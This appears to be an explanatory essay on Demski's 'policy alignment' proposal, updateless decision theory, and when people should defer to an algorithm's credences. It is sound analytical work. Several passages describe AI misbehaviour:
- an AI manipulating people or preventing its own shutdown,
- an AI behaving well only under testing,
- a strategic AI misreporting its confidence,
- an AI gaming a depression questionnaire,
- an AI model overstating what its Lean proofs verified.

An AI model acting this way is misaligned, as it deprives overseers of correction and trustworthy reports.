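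*Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* (2012) illustrates the argument with an AI that writes a program to face Omega on its behalf. The program will have enough computing power to work out the digit, but the AI doesn't, and the AI will keep the winnings. The AI only has to decide whether the program should pay, which amounts to accepting or refusing a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even. The AI should clearly accept. People who build an AI that is better at mathematics than they are would be in the same position as this AI.

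The post also concludes that a consistent agent seems bound to keep paying even if the digit becomes as obvious to it as 2 + 2 = 4. One commenter objects that the problem then stops making sense. If the digit is odd, Omega has to work out what the AI would have done after finding it even, but a correct check could never have found that. Nesov answers that Omega can take the AI's program, replace the part that calculates the digit with a fixed answer, and see what the rest of the program does. This is easy enough to imagine for a digit stored in a database, but much harder for a fact such as 2 + 2 = 4, on which most of the program's other calculations depend.

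An AI can pay Omega and still use what it knows. *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* (2013) suggests that an agent should pay Omega but still calculate the digit when offered an ordinary bet. Policy alignment gives the same result. If a stranger offers even odds on whether the digit is odd, a person who trusts the AI's memory will want it to look the digit up and bet accordingly, because the payoff doesn't depend on what the AI would have done if the digit had been different.

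The human also has to believe that Omega didn't choose the digit in order to win. Another reader of Nesov's second post pointed out that Omega could look up the digits first and ask only about even ones. In the thought experiment, Omega doesn't do this, but a swindler would. With these sums, paying is worthwhile only if the human thinks there is more than about a 1% chance that someone making such an offer would have picked an odd digit. Most people would put the chance lower than that for a stranger on the street, so a policy-aligned AI would keep the money.

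### The box with $10 or $1,000

Demski told the baffled commenter that the example wouldn't convince anyone who thinks it is wrong to pay, and offered another. The AI can take all or half of the money in a box. Omega puts in $1,000 if it predicts that the AI will take half, and $10 otherwise. Omega predicts this with a quick, simple program, and the AI started out with a mathematical database that includes a short proof of exactly what the program does.

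The value-learning agent therefore knows from the start how much is in the box. It takes everything, because all of the money is more than half of it, whatever the amount. Omega predicted this, so the agent gets only $10. A human who hasn't seen the proof but trusts Omega's predictions would expect $500 from taking half and $10 from taking everything, so a policy-aligned agent takes half and gets $500. (Demski wrote that the policy-aligned agent may well take *all* the money. The commenter asked whether he meant half, which is what the argument needs.) Taking half has the higher expected value as long as the human thinks the prediction has more than about a 67% chance of being right.

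Another reader objected that, since Omega's choice depends on the AI's policy, any proof of what Omega does also proves what the AI does, leaving the AI nothing to decide. The reader added that if the proof isn't among the AI's starting beliefs, a value-learning agent with a good decision theory can get the $500 too. Demski replied that the AI might not recognise the proof as being about itself, especially if Omega reasons from different axioms. It would then treat the amount in the box as settled and its own choice as still open. He agreed that removing the proof from the AI's starting beliefs would help, but only if the AI still knew enough to understand how the game works.

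This seems a stronger example than the digit of pi, because the agent that takes half really ends up $490 richer. *Two Types of Updatelessness* distinguishes two kinds of problem, which helps to explain why. In some, the agent itself gains by deciding as its earlier self would have wished. In others, such as counterfactual mugging, the gain goes to other possible selves that the agent no longer believes in, so whether it counts as a gain depends entirely on the agent's starting credences. But the box shows only that some starting beliefs include too much information. The value-learning agent would do just as well with any beliefs that included the rules of the game but not the proof, even if they weren't the human's.

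### How much should the starting beliefs contain?

If the problem is that the AI started out knowing too much, its designers could start it with almost no knowledge. The standard choice is the Solomonoff prior, starting credences that give some weight to every world a computer program could generate and more weight to worlds with shorter programs. Demski calls an agent that judges policies by this prior "too updateless".

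An ordinary agent with this prior would stop considering most other worlds once it saw it was on Earth, but an updateless agent never stops considering them. Suppose the prior gives our world a weight of 0.01 and some strange world 0.03. The inhabitants of the strange world offer to raise $U_H$ there by 10 points if the AI lowers it by 20 points here. The deal is worth 0.03 × 10 − 0.01 × 20 = +0.1, so the AI accepts, and no amount of evidence that it is on Earth will change its decision. In Demski's version, the inhabitants are Omegas who want the AI to serve alien values in most universes, including ours. He doesn't think this particular bargain is likely, but he finds it quite plausible that some strange worlds have more weight than ours in the Solomonoff prior and might make such an offer.

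Six years later, in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, Demski gave a simpler case, in which an agent initially thinks it equally likely to find itself on Earth or in Lizard World. The lizards reward agents whose policy is to update in the ordinary way everywhere else. If the reward is large enough, an updateless agent on Earth will refuse to pay Omega because of lizards that don't exist. One reader objected that such effects might cancel out, since as many worlds might punish a given behaviour as reward it. Demski admitted that he had overstated his case, but he still doubted that everything would cancel out. He expected many situations in which imaginary worlds would influence such an agent more than what it knew about its own world.

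Dai asked whether ordinary agents have the same problem, since someone might give up apples for life because they expect a god to reward them for it after death. Demski thought updateless agents are worse off, since they face both this problem and the lizards. An updating agent could ignore the lizards once it knew it was on Earth.

Demski says in his discussion of the box that the human's beliefs are the right ones to hold fixed, and he calls this essentially the main point of his post. People know that they live on Earth but don't know the millionth digit of pi. An AI that uses their credences will make a bargain with another universe only if people would approve of it. Another advantage, which Demski presents as speculative, is that such an AI may not need a general theory of what an agent should treat as unknown in mathematics.

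The human's beliefs are certainly a better starting point than the other two. But beliefs that exclude strange worlds also make some true but surprising hypotheses impossible to learn. In a 2024 post, Demski says that agents need broad starting beliefs to learn, but that an updateless agent with broad beliefs probably won't learn. People's beliefs may happen to strike a good balance, but nothing guarantees it, and the beliefs of someone who takes the lizards seriously would fail in both ways.

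### Fixing one state of belief for ever

It also matters when the beliefs are fixed. A patient who thinks trials are worthless today might change their mind after taking a statistics course next month. *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)* criticises the lack of agreement among supporters of updateless decision theory about how far back an agent should go for its starting beliefs. The post argues that errors in those beliefs become much more serious, since a single early mistake about mathematics could permanently commit an agent to a bad strategy.

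If the patient had already thought that such a course would improve their judgement, nobody would have to tell a policy-aligned AI to start again after it. The patient's original credences would already favour a policy of treating trials as the patient does after studying them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong, makes the general point in a comment on *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (Soto, 2024), saying that to an updateless agent, learning is just reacting to new information as its past self would want. Soto agrees, but thinks that updateless agents will probably do worse on average in complex environments, partly because of "trapped priors", starting beliefs that an agent can't escape. A patient who was sure that statistics courses mislead people would have such a prior.

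Dai raised a deeper doubt in a comment on *Policy Alignment*. He was so confused about what his starting credences should be that he might not want an AI to use any of them uncritically. He thought this depended on what probabilities are. If they measure something objective, such as how real each possible world is, he would want the AI to use its greater intelligence to find the correct ones. If they measure how much he cares about each world, he might want it to use his own. He was surprised that Demski hadn't mentioned this.

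Demski gave two answers. He said that $P_H$ would change a great deal in response to philosophical arguments, to the extent that Dai recognised his own confusion. A policy chosen using $P_H$ would therefore have the AI act very differently if such arguments turned up, and might have it devote a lot of computing power to looking for them.

But Demski said he accepted policy alignment only as far as he accepted updateless decision theory, "which is not entirely". He was unsure whether people should think their credences contain anything worth locking in forever. He had the same doubt about a logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns credences to mathematical statements and improves them as it runs. If we stop it after an hour, we have no obvious reason to treat its credences as final.

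Demski's 2024 post develops this doubt. Omega comes back every week and asks for another $100 because of the *same* coin toss. If the coin had landed the other way, Omega would have paid $10,000 each week. An updateless agent pays every time, because the calculation that justified the first payment also justifies the rest. After a hundred weeks, the agent has paid $10,000 for the sake of an outcome that never happened. Demski expects many readers to feel like fools by then, though some commenters were happy to keep paying.

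Demski describes a possible remedy, a condition he calls Eventual Learning. The agent still judges policies by beliefs it held in the past, but the date of those beliefs keeps moving forward. It might use one-year-old beliefs now and five-year-old beliefs a decade from now. It can therefore pay Omega for a while after each toss, but will eventually take any given fact into account, including how the coin landed. Demski uses the condition mainly to show that an updateless agent can refuse to learn in a way that seems bad, and he doesn't insist that rational agents must satisfy it.

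In the post, Demski also returns to the advice to give an AI exactly our own beliefs, and points out that we don't know exactly what those are. Suppose the AI's designers have narrowed them down to two candidates, and acting on one would be catastrophic by the standards of the other. People can't tell which is right, but the AI will be able to. The designers will surely want it to find out and drop the wrong candidate, so on this question it should update in the ordinary way.

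A commenter replied that an updateless agent would do this anyway. If one of two envelopes holds $100 and the other leads to a loss of $10,000, the best policy is to work out which is which before opening either, and an updateless agent will choose that policy. Demski agreed that this works in simple cases, but gave an example where it doesn't, in which an AI is learning people's values. The AI thinks people are equally likely to value rainbows or puppies. Filling the universe with rainbows is worth 100 if people value rainbows, and filling it with puppies is worth 90 if they value puppies. The AI will be able to observe which they value.

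In the simple version, people care only about the world they actually live in. In the other version, they care just as much about what the AI would have made if their values had been different. Demski calls hypotheses like the second "nosy neighbours". The table shows the expected utility of each policy.

| Policy | Only the actual world counts | Both possible worlds count |
|---|---|---|
| Always make rainbows | 50 | 100 |
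| Always make puppies | 45 | 90 |
| Make what people turn out to value | 95 | 95 |
| Make the opposite | 0 | 95 |

In the simple version, the AI makes what people turn out to value. With nosy neighbours, it makes rainbows whatever it observes. The same can happen when the AI is trying to learn what people believe. The commenter asked whether nosy-neighbour hypotheses make any sense. Demski thought they could, since someone might, for example, put some value on mathematical statements and so care about more than the actual world. He added that his argument would hold even if they didn't, because a broad set of starting beliefs contains a lot of nonsense that is hard to rule out without learning.

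Demski's formula avoids this problem if the AI updates normally while it works out what $P_H$ and $U_H$ are, and only afterwards judges plans by fixed credences. It would then learn that people value puppies before it compared any policies. But Demski thinks that people are in the same position as the AI with two candidates, because they are still working out what to believe. He came to think that they are uncertain more about which credences they would endorse than about which ones they have.

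## When would people want an AI to act on beliefs other than their own?

People who are unsure of their own credences often know whose they would rather rely on. A patient may have a hunch about a lump and still want a hospital's diagnostic program to decide whether it needs a biopsy. An AI that judges plans by the patient's credences will then use the program, because those credences favour following the program's advice. This is a large part of Demski's answer to the charge that human beliefs are poor. In the comments under *Policy Alignment*, he gives the general rule that if a person trusts an algorithm's beliefs more than their own, the AI can maximise the person's utility by the algorithm's credences, since the person would prefer that.

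The rule also covers algorithms that the person would trust only under some condition, if the AI can check that condition. The patient may know nothing about the program but believe that anything that has beaten specialists on ten thousand scans deserves trust. The AI can look up the program's record and, if it meets that standard, use the program without teaching the patient any radiology, because the patient needs only a sound idea of what makes a source reliable.

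### Must the AI judge the particular answer?

A commenter asked for a case in which a policy-aligned AI does something its human wouldn't. Demski described a person who can turn everyday management problems at work into formal planning problems, and an AI with a subroutine (a self-contained part of a program) that solves them. The person wants to know the answers and trusts the subroutine not to choose plans that solve the problem as stated but cause trouble elsewhere, so the AI uses it and tells them the answers. If the person did expect such plans, the AI wouldn't use the subroutine.

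Another commenter doubted that the AI would give the answer. The AI judges its actions by the person's present credences, and the action here is "tell them this particular string", which the person probably doesn't believe is the solution. If the AI could treat "tell them the right answer" as a single action, it could presumably treat "do the right thing" as one too, which would bring back the all-out pursuit of utility that policy alignment was supposed to prevent.

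We can test the objection with numbers. Suppose a manager needs a rota, and exactly one of 1,000 candidates will work. Trying a rota that works is worth +10, trying one that fails is worth −1, and saying nothing is worth 0. The manager has no idea which rota will work, so she gives each a probability of 0.001. By her beliefs, the expected value of an AI announcing any one of them is 0.001 × 10 − 0.999 × 1, or about −0.99, so the AI seems bound to say nothing.

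But, as with the lottery ticket, Demski's formula evaluates a different action, that of saying "417" *if the subroutine outputs 417*. In 999 cases out of 1,000, the subroutine outputs something else and this choice makes no difference. If the manager thinks the subroutine is right 95% of the time, then in the remaining case 417 has a 95% chance of working, and announcing it is worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 1 = +9.45. So the AI announces it. The reply works as long as the manager's credences connect the subroutine's output to the truth. With these payoffs, she only has to think the output has more than a 1 in 11 chance of being right.

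The worry about "do the right thing" has a similar answer. An AI needs some procedure for finding the right thing, and the manager's credences determine how good she expects that procedure to be. A policy-aligned AI will use its own judgement only where she would trust it, which might be only for rotas. If she would trust it about everything, it will act much as a value-learning agent would.

The objection is still partly right, because the content of an answer can be evidence that it is wrong. Suppose the subroutine recommends a rota with nobody on the night shift, and the manager had thought there was a one in a million chance that such a rota would work. She thinks the subroutine errs once in twenty runs, and that when it errs, it is equally likely to produce any of the wrong rotas. Given her beliefs, the chance that it recommends this rota because it works is about one in a million, and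 the chance that it recommends it by mistake is about 50 in a million. The rota therefore has only about a 2% chance of working, so the AI stays silent. If she thought the subroutine erred only once in a million runs, the same recommendation would almost certainly be right.

Demski told the objector he would try to write up a proof that the AI can do what he thought it could, but he doesn't seem to have published one. He also admitted that the example isn't fully satisfying, because people can easily be wrong about which subroutines to trust.

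### When does it make sense to defer?

Philosophers have worked out more exactly what it means to trust someone else's credences. In *Deference Done Better*, Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021) ask how a person's credences must relate to an expert's for the person to count as deferring. Their "expert" can be anything with credences worth deferring to, so it could be a computer program as well as a better-informed person.

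The most natural answer is a principle called Reflection, which requires people to adopt the expert's credences once they know what those are. If $Q$ stands for the expert's credences, whatever they turn out to be, and $q$ is one particular set of credences the expert might have, Reflection requires that for every claim $A$

$$P_H(A \mid Q = q) = q(A).$$

Reflection, the rule that people should copy an expert's credences, works only for experts who are certain that their own credences are the ones to defer to. Dorst and colleagues call the others modest. Suppose a program gives an 80% chance that its credences are the expert ones and a 20% chance that a rival's are. Someone who supposes that the program is the expert must be 100% sure that it is, but Reflection tells them to copy the program's credences, including the 80%. So nobody can satisfy Reflection while thinking that the expert might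 be modest, even though people often defer to self-doubting experts.

A popular repair, New Reflection, tells people to adopt the credences that the expert would have after learning that it is the expert:

$$P_H(A \mid Q = q) = q(A \mid Q = q).$$

This removes the contradiction but allows people to "defer" to an expert who is always wrong. Suppose either $a$ or $b$ is true, and a person gives each a credence of 0.5. If $a$ is true, the expert has a credence of 0.2 in $a$ and 0.8 in $b$. If $b$ is true, these figures are swapped. The person knows all this, so they know the expert always favours the wrong answer. Yet they satisfy New Reflection, because an expert who learned which of the two sets of credences was the expert's would also learn which answer was true, and so would the person.

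Dorst and colleagues propose a test based on decisions instead. A person defers to an expert if they would be at least as happy for any decision they faced to be based on the expert's credences as on their own. They call this condition Value and compare it to giving someone power of attorney. The expert is supposed to use the person's own utilities, so only the beliefs differ.

The table applies the three principles to a person who gives $a$ and $b$ a credence of 0.5 each. A winning bet is worth +1 and a losing bet −1. The last column shows the person's expected payoff if they let the expert choose between a bet on $a$ and a bet on $b$. If they choose for themselves, their expected payoff is 0.

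| Expert's credence in the true answer | Reflection | New Reflection | Value | Expert chooses the bet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 if $a$, 0.2 if $b$ | fails | holds | fails | −1 |
| 0.9 if $a$, 0.8 if $b$ | fails | holds | holds | +1 |
| 1 if $a$, 1 if $b$ | holds | holds | holds | +1 |

The expert in the second row is modest but clearly worth listening to, and only Value separates it from the first.

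It would be hard to check Value directly, since it covers every possible decision. But Dorst and colleagues prove that it is equivalent to a condition on estimates, which they call Total Trust. For any quantity $X$ and any number $t$,

$$E_H[X \mid E_Q[X] \ge t] \ge t,$$

where $E_Q[X]$ is the expert's estimate of $X$. If a person learns that the expert's estimate is at least $t$, their own estimate must be at least $t$ as well. It may be higher, so they don't have to copy the expert.

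Someone who lacks Total Trust will want to keep at least one decision for themselves. Suppose an art valuer gives prices in whole pounds, and a collector thinks that paintings the valuer prices at £1,000 or more are worth only £900 on average. If the collector were offered either a painting or £999.50 in cash, and the valuer chose for them, the valuer would take the painting whenever they priced it at £1,000 or more. The collector would expect to lose £99.50 each time, so they would rather take the cash without asking the valuer.

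### Trusting each claim but not the plan

Dorst and colleagues show that someone who trusts a program about every single claim need not trust it with decisions. In their example, a person gives three possibilities credences of 0.17, 0.56 and 0.27. An expert has one of three sets of credences, depending on which possibility is true. If the person learns that the expert is at least 70% sure of some claim, they become at least 70% sure of it too. The same holds for every claim and every percentage, including claims conditional on other claims.

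Suppose a plan is worth 29 in the first possibility, −3 in the second and −13 in the third. The expert will recommend it in every case, since its expected value is 6.9, 0.3 or 0.6, depending on the expert's credences. The person expects it to be worth 0.17 × 29 − 0.56 × 3 − 0.27 × 13 = −0.26, so they would rather do nothing. Because the expert recommends the plan whatever is true, the person learns nothing new from the recommendation.

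This matters for AI systems because people usually test them on single questions. A patient might trust a program's probability for every diagnosis and every side effect and still have reason to reject the treatment it recommends. Policy alignment handles this case correctly if $P_H$ is coherent, because it uses the person's credences to compare the plans themselves. An AI would be wrong to treat trust in the program's answers as permission to follow all of the program's plans.

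Total Trust is also closely connected to accuracy. Under a fair measure of accuracy, such as the Brier score, forecasters always expect to score best by reporting the credences they really have. Dorst and colleagues prove that a person satisfies Value exactly when they expect the expert to be at least as accurate as they are by every such measure, provided the measures cover estimates of quantities as well as credences in claims. If the measures cover only credences in claims, the condition is too weak, as the example of the three possibilities shows.

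So, in a precise sense, a person who thinks an algorithm is more accurate should want an AI to use it. But both halves of the equivalence concern what the person expects, so someone who is badly mistaken about an algorithm can still have Total Trust in it.

### Why evidence is better than obedience

Dorst and colleagues relate Value to a line of work that began with the statistician I. J. Good in 1967. Good showed that someone who maximises expected utility should never refuse free information before a decision. In the notation used above for policies,

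$$\sum_e P_H(e)\,\max_a E_H[U_H \mid e, a] \;\ge\; \max_a \sum_e P_H(e)\, E_H[U_H \mid e, a].$$

The left side is the expected utility of looking first and then choosing the best action given what one finds. The right side is the expected utility of choosing without looking. The inequality holds because someone who looks can still do what they would have done anyway, and will switch only if another action then seems better. A shopper who reads a free review before buying a phone gains nothing if the review couldn't have changed their choice, and otherwise expects to gain something. The theorem assumes that looking takes no money, time or effort, that it doesn't change the outcome in any other way, and that people update correctly on what they find.

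An AI that can easily run an algorithm can also use its output as information. A policy-aligned AI can choose among all the ways of responding to that output, including ignoring it and following it, so its best policy must be at least as good as either by the person's credences.

Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, give an example in which it is strictly better to let someone with different beliefs decide. A woman thinks rain is as likely as not. Her forecaster will put the chance of rain at either 60% or 40%, and she thinks the forecaster is far too cautious. If the forecast is 60%, she will be certain of rain, and if it is 40%, she will be certain of no rain. Someone will offer her a bet that gains $1 − x$ dollars if it rains and loses $x$ dollars if it doesn't. Whatever $x$ is, she expects to do at least as well by letting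 the forecaster decide as by deciding without the forecast.

Yet the forecaster will sometimes turn down a bet the woman would want to accept. If $x$ is 0.9 and the forecast is 60%, the forecaster expects 0.6 × 0.1 − 0.4 × 0.9 = −$0.30 and declines. Once the woman hears "60%", she is certain she would gain $0.10. An AI that replaced her credences with the forecaster's would also decline, while one that used the forecast as evidence under her credences would accept.

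Demski's rule is therefore a useful shortcut, but it is exactly right only when the person would copy the algorithm's credences on hearing them. Otherwise, the person's beliefs still add information, even if the algorithm is much more accurate. For instance, a doctor's estimates may be better than the patient's, but the patient may know that this doctor is always too pessimistic about surgery.

### Trust about some things and not others

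Total Trust in its full form covers every quantity, and hardly anybody deserves that much trust. In an example from Dorst and colleagues, people rely on a weather forecaster for tomorrow's weather but not for whether to throw out last weekend's bananas. Their paper therefore allows for local trust. A person values an expert's credences about the weather if they would let the expert settle any decision whose outcome depends only on the weather. The woman in Herrmann and colleagues' example trusts the forecaster locally, with every bet on rain but not with bets about the forecaster's own accuracy.

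Policy alignment can use local trust directly. The AI can consult one algorithm about medicine and another about traffic, and rely on the person for what they know about themselves. It can also use the person's credences to decide which questions fall within each algorithm's domain. If a patient trusts a diagnostic program less for a rare tropical disease than for pneumonia, the AI will give the program's answers about the tropical disease less weight.

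The conditions for trusting an algorithm are stricter when it has goals of its own. Herrmann and colleagues prove that if a person would hand over *every* decision to an agent whose values might differ from theirs, then on learning exactly what the agent believes and wants, the person must come to share its preferences between actions. They conclude that handing over every decision requires near-perfect alignment of values, but handing over particular kinds of decision doesn't. For example, many people let a financial adviser invest for them, despite fees they would rather not pay, because the better returns more than cover the fees.

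A policy-aligned AI avoids some of this problem when an algorithm outputs only credences, since it can combine them with $U_H$. It can't do this when the algorithm outputs a finished plan, as the subroutine does in Demski's example. The person then has to judge the subroutine's goal as well as its predictive accuracy.

Herrmann and colleagues argue that accuracy alone isn't enough, because an AI with greater reach will face different decisions than the person would have. It may have options that people lack, such as sophisticated manipulation, or get into high-stakes automated negotiations. Even someone who expected the AI to make every decision better than they would might refuse to delegate if they expected it to end up in much worse situations. Similarly, a passenger might be safer driving themselves than riding with a more skilful driver who chooses mountain roads.

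### Trusting something that is still learning

So far we have assumed that the person has coherent credences, meaning they have worked out every logical consequence of what they know. Real people can't do that, and an algorithm is appealing partly because it works out consequences they have missed. A theory of trust between people and AI should cover reasoners who haven't yet worked out all the consequences of what they know.

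The leading model of such a reasoner is logical induction. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes a logical inductor as setting a price each day for every statement of arithmetic, as if the statement were a stock, while a slow process of deduction reveals more theorems. The price is the inductor's credence in the statement, and it can be reasonable long before anyone has proved or refuted the statement.

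"Logical Induction" proves that a logical inductor comes to trust its own future prices. Roughly, if it supposes that its price for a statement will be above 0.8 at some later date, then on that supposition it now gives the statement a credence of at least about 0.8. This has the same form as Total Trust, but covers single statements. The result also concerns the long run, so it doesn't establish how much thinking an inductor needs before it trusts itself this well. More importantly, the inductor and its later self follow the same procedure, whereas policy alignment needs people to trust something built differently from themselves.

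Demski saw this gap in 2018. Replying to Dai's doubts about fixing one set of credences for good, he suspected that there was something non-obvious to say about how far $P_H$ trusts other sets of beliefs. This question has since become his main line of research. According to the *Abram Demski* page for applicants to MATS, a research training programme, he models human scientific and philosophical progress as one logical inductor and the progress of AI as another, and wants to know when the first should trust the second.

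In his 2026 post *what comes with cheap math*, Demski describes how he and Anson Berns tried to extend the results of Dorst and colleagues to logical inductors. They did most of the work with Claude Opus 4.8, an AI model, and had it check the proofs in Lean, a program that verifies mathematical arguments. Demski had not yet read the Lean proofs or even the exact theorem statements. Instead, he had questioned the AI about them, and several times he had found big gaps between what the AI claimed and what Lean had verified. He expected to find more.

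Demski lists large gaps between the theorems and reality, which would remain even if the theorems hold up. The model ignores updateless reasoning, so it can't supply the proof he promised in 2018, which was about an updateless AI. It also ignores self-fulfilling prophecies. If a program causes a bank to collapse by predicting that it will, the program will have an excellent record, but its prediction won't have been useful to anyone. His two earlier papers on trust, which he summarises in *understanding trust project update*, address the related problem of agents whose actions may modify or disrupt their own reasoning.

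### Models that track what people care about

In 2021, Demski applied the idea of trust to a case in which people want to be rid of depression but the AI's model has no variable for it. He proposed that an AI should pursue people's values using models that, *according to human beliefs*, track the things people care about. People need good reason to think the model's estimates are accurate, but they don't need to understand the model.

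To show that someone can hold such a belief, Demski imagines a practising psychiatrist with a degree in philosophy and a doctorate in psychology. She has just won a Nobel Prize for a new theory of depression that has led to better drugs and therapies. A person talking to her might well trust her judgement of how depressed someone is more than their own, even if they couldn't follow her theory. They would still be using their own idea of depression, because they would be trusting her to measure what they had in mind.

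The AI's estimates have to correlate with the real severity of the depression, as people conceive of it, not with people's estimates of it. Otherwise the AI could succeed just by convincing a patient that she had recovered.

Correlation is a weaker requirement than Total Trust. Suppose the AI rates depression from 0 to 100, and the patient believes that its ratings are always exactly 20 points too low. By her beliefs, the ratings correlate perfectly with the true levels. But if the AI's rules call for treatment at 50, she wouldn't want it to decide by its own ratings, because she thinks it would rate people at 60 as 40 and leave them untreated. A policy-aligned AI would treat them, because it would use her credences, by which a rating of 40 means 60.

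Demski says the correlation should be robust, which is the hard part of the criterion. Suppose a clinic's questionnaire has tracked depression well for years. If an AI starts choosing treatments by their effect on the score, it may find that coaching patients to give cheerful answers improves the score fastest. The score tracked depression only while nobody was trying to change it. People would have to believe that the AI's estimates will stay accurate even when the AI acts on them, and its record from before it began acting on them can't fully establish that.

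There is a similar difficulty with the psychiatrist's credentials. They impress us because we know roughly what people must do to earn a doctorate or a Nobel Prize, and because her patients have recovered. We have much less experience of what an AI's success on tests implies about its behaviour elsewhere.

### Is the trust well placed?

A person who mistakes a fool for an expert can satisfy Total Trust, and a policy-aligned AI will then follow the fool. The trusted-algorithm reply therefore depends on how accurate people's beliefs are about sources, rather than about medicine or floods. This is often an improvement, since one good judgement about a source can correct thousands of poor judgements about the world, although one bad judgement about a source can also spoil thousands of decisions.

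Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) conclude in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* that people deciding everyday moral dilemmas follow an AI's advice, though not unconditionally. For policy alignment, it matters whether the advice they resist is the bad advice. Someone who half-trusts every adviser may be as cautious overall as someone who follows only the good ones, but an AI acting on the first person's credences will ignore much good advice and follow much bad advice.

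A track record can help people tell the difference, and quickly when the sources differ in skill. Suppose someone can't tell whether a program is right 90% or 99% of the time. After it gives 100 correct answers in a row, the odds that its accuracy is 99% rather than 90% have risen by a factor of nearly 14,000.

People can learn much less from the record if the program might behave well only while they are checking it. Suppose they start with a 50% credence that the program is right 90% of the time, 49% that it is right 99% of the time, and 1% that it answers every test correctly but will betray them when it matters. After 100 correct answers, their credence in the last possibility should rise to about 5%, because an honest program that is right 99% of the time would probably have made a mistake by then. A perfect record on easy tests would therefore not be enough to justify the earlier plan,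 which gains 10 if the AI is right and loses 1,000 if it is wrong, because people would need to be about 99% sure of the AI.

A source may also misrepresent how sure it is. *The Confidence Game* (2026) models a user who decides whether to delegate a task to an AI after it reports high or low confidence. An honest AI reports truthfully, while a strategic one reports whatever will win it tasks. In the model, a user who is nearly sure that the AI is honest should keep the task when it reports low confidence, because the report is a real warning. Blind trust, where she delegates whatever the AI reports, is reasonable only if the AI is very able and there is a fair chance that it is a strategic AI reporting low confidence on an easy task.

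This mathematical result is about ideal players, so it doesn't show how real users behave, but it gives a good reason to value modest experts. Someone who trusts an honest program should want the AI to take the program's uncertainty seriously, and a policy-aligned AI would do so.

### An AI that needs trust can produce it

If an AI is allowed to use its own judgement only where people trust it, the quickest way for it to gain more freedom may be to make them trust it. The earlier worry about an AI that explains its plans until people approve applies here too, because its explanations could win trust it doesn't deserve. People can't treat feeling convinced as a sign that an argument is good, since a skilled enough persuader might have convinced them of the opposite.

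The obvious remedy is to judge plans only by the beliefs people have now. Suppose the AI could raise the patient's credence in the drug from 0.2 to 0.9. Giving the drug would be worth +8 by the beliefs they would have afterwards, so an AI that used those beliefs would have a reason to persuade them. But giving the drug is worth −6 by their present beliefs, whether or not the AI first says whatever it takes to persuade them. Persuasion therefore gains the AI nothing, unless the patient already thinks that being persuaded would be a sign that the drug works.

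Patients will often count a good explanation as evidence, and rightly, since otherwise nobody could teach them anything. Suppose this patient thinks the AI's case would convince them 95% of the time if the drug helps, and 5% of the time if it harms. Explaining first and giving the drug only if they are convinced is then worth 0.2 × 0.95 × 10 − 0.8 × 0.05 × 10 = +1.5, so the AI explains. This policy stays worthwhile as long as the patient thinks the AI would convince them to take a harmful drug less than about 24% of the time.

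But if they would actually fall for a bad case 60% of the time, the policy is worth −2.9, and the AI will follow it anyway. Judging by present beliefs protects people who know how easily they can be fooled much more than it protects others. An AI that knew its case was weak would have to take that into account, because its information state includes what it knows. But an AI that was sincerely wrong about the drug would argue just as well and know of no weakness to disclose.

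It also matters which moment's beliefs the AI acts on. In one of the two versions that Demski's 2021 post compares, the AI always serves the person as they are at that moment. Today, it has no reason to change what the person will believe tomorrow, unless the person would welcome the change today. But if their beliefs change for the worse anyway, the AI will follow the new ones tomorrow. Such an AI may undo its own earlier work, but Demski notes that it is only as inconsistent as the person it serves. A commenter replied that this isn't much comfort, since the same inconsistency can do far more damage in something more capable than a person.

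In the other version, the AI serves the person as they were when they switched it on. It is more consistent, but harder to correct. If the person later changes their mind, the AI might manipulate them or prevent them from shutting it down so that it can keep pursuing what they used to want. If it works as intended, it will do this only where their earlier self would have approved, but people rarely know in advance which of their future changes of mind will be improvements.

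Demski thought the best proposal he had seen was one he believed came from Armstrong. Before comparing plans, the AI would delete from its model every route by which its actions could manipulate people, so that it couldn't count on any benefit from manipulation. It is hard to identify those routes. A doctor's explanation and a salesman's pitch can both raise a patient's confidence from 0.2 to 0.9, and both may contain only true statements. To tell them apart, the AI needs to know which of the patient's reactions are good reasoning and which are weaknesses that someone has exploited.

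## Can the irrational part of human beliefs be separated from the rest?

Demski leaves a version of this problem open for human credences in general. Unlimited computing power would reveal every consequence of what people believe, but it wouldn't correct the bias of someone who demands strong evidence from strangers and almost none from friends. Demski therefore concedes in *Policy Alignment* that the AI still has to decide which parts of $P_H$ are "irrational" and which are "real", just as a value-learning agent must for $U_H$.

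Demski finds it intuitive that an AI should learn which human choices are mistakes and discard them, but he doubts that it should discard human beliefs in the same way. Many mistakes are beliefs, however. A gambler who thinks that red is due after five blacks has formed a belief through bad reasoning. An AI that keeps all such beliefs will bet on red, but one that discards every belief it disagrees with becomes a value-learning agent.

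### Repair by arithmetic

The simplest method makes people's credences coherent while changing them as little as possible. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.7 in a claim A and 0.5 in not-A. These should add up to 1 but add up to 1.2. The nearest coherent pair is 0.6 and 0.4. The table gives the total squared error of each pair, as in the Brier score.

| Credences in A and not-A | Error if A is true | Error if A is false |
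|---|---|---|
| 0.7 and 0.5 (original) | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| 0.6 and 0.4 (nearest coherent pair) | 0.32 | 0.72 |
| 0.583 and 0.417 (original pair divided by 1.2) | 0.35 | 0.68 |

The nearest coherent pair has a smaller error than the original whether A is true or false, so the AI can make this repair without knowing anything about A. Dividing both numbers by 1.2 also makes them coherent, but it slightly increases the error if A is true.

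Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007) prove in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* that for any incoherent set of credences, there is a coherent set that scores better in every possible outcome. No other set scores better than a coherent set in every possible outcome. The result holds for the Brier score and for every other continuous measure of accuracy that is fair in the sense described earlier.

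The theorem doesn't determine which repair to choose. In an example from the same paper, someone has a credence of 0.95 in E and 0.55 in F, although E can't happen without F. Credences of 0.6 and 0.9 score better in every case, as do 0.75 and 0.75, the nearest coherent pair. The first repair implies a 30% chance that F happens without E, and the second implies no chance. If a plan pays off only when F happens without E, the choice of repair determines whether the AI adopts it. *How to quantify the coherence of a set of beliefs* (2024) suggests that people who learn that their beliefs are incoherent may want to move to the "closest" coherent set. This is a sensible convention, but following it doesn't show what they believed all along.

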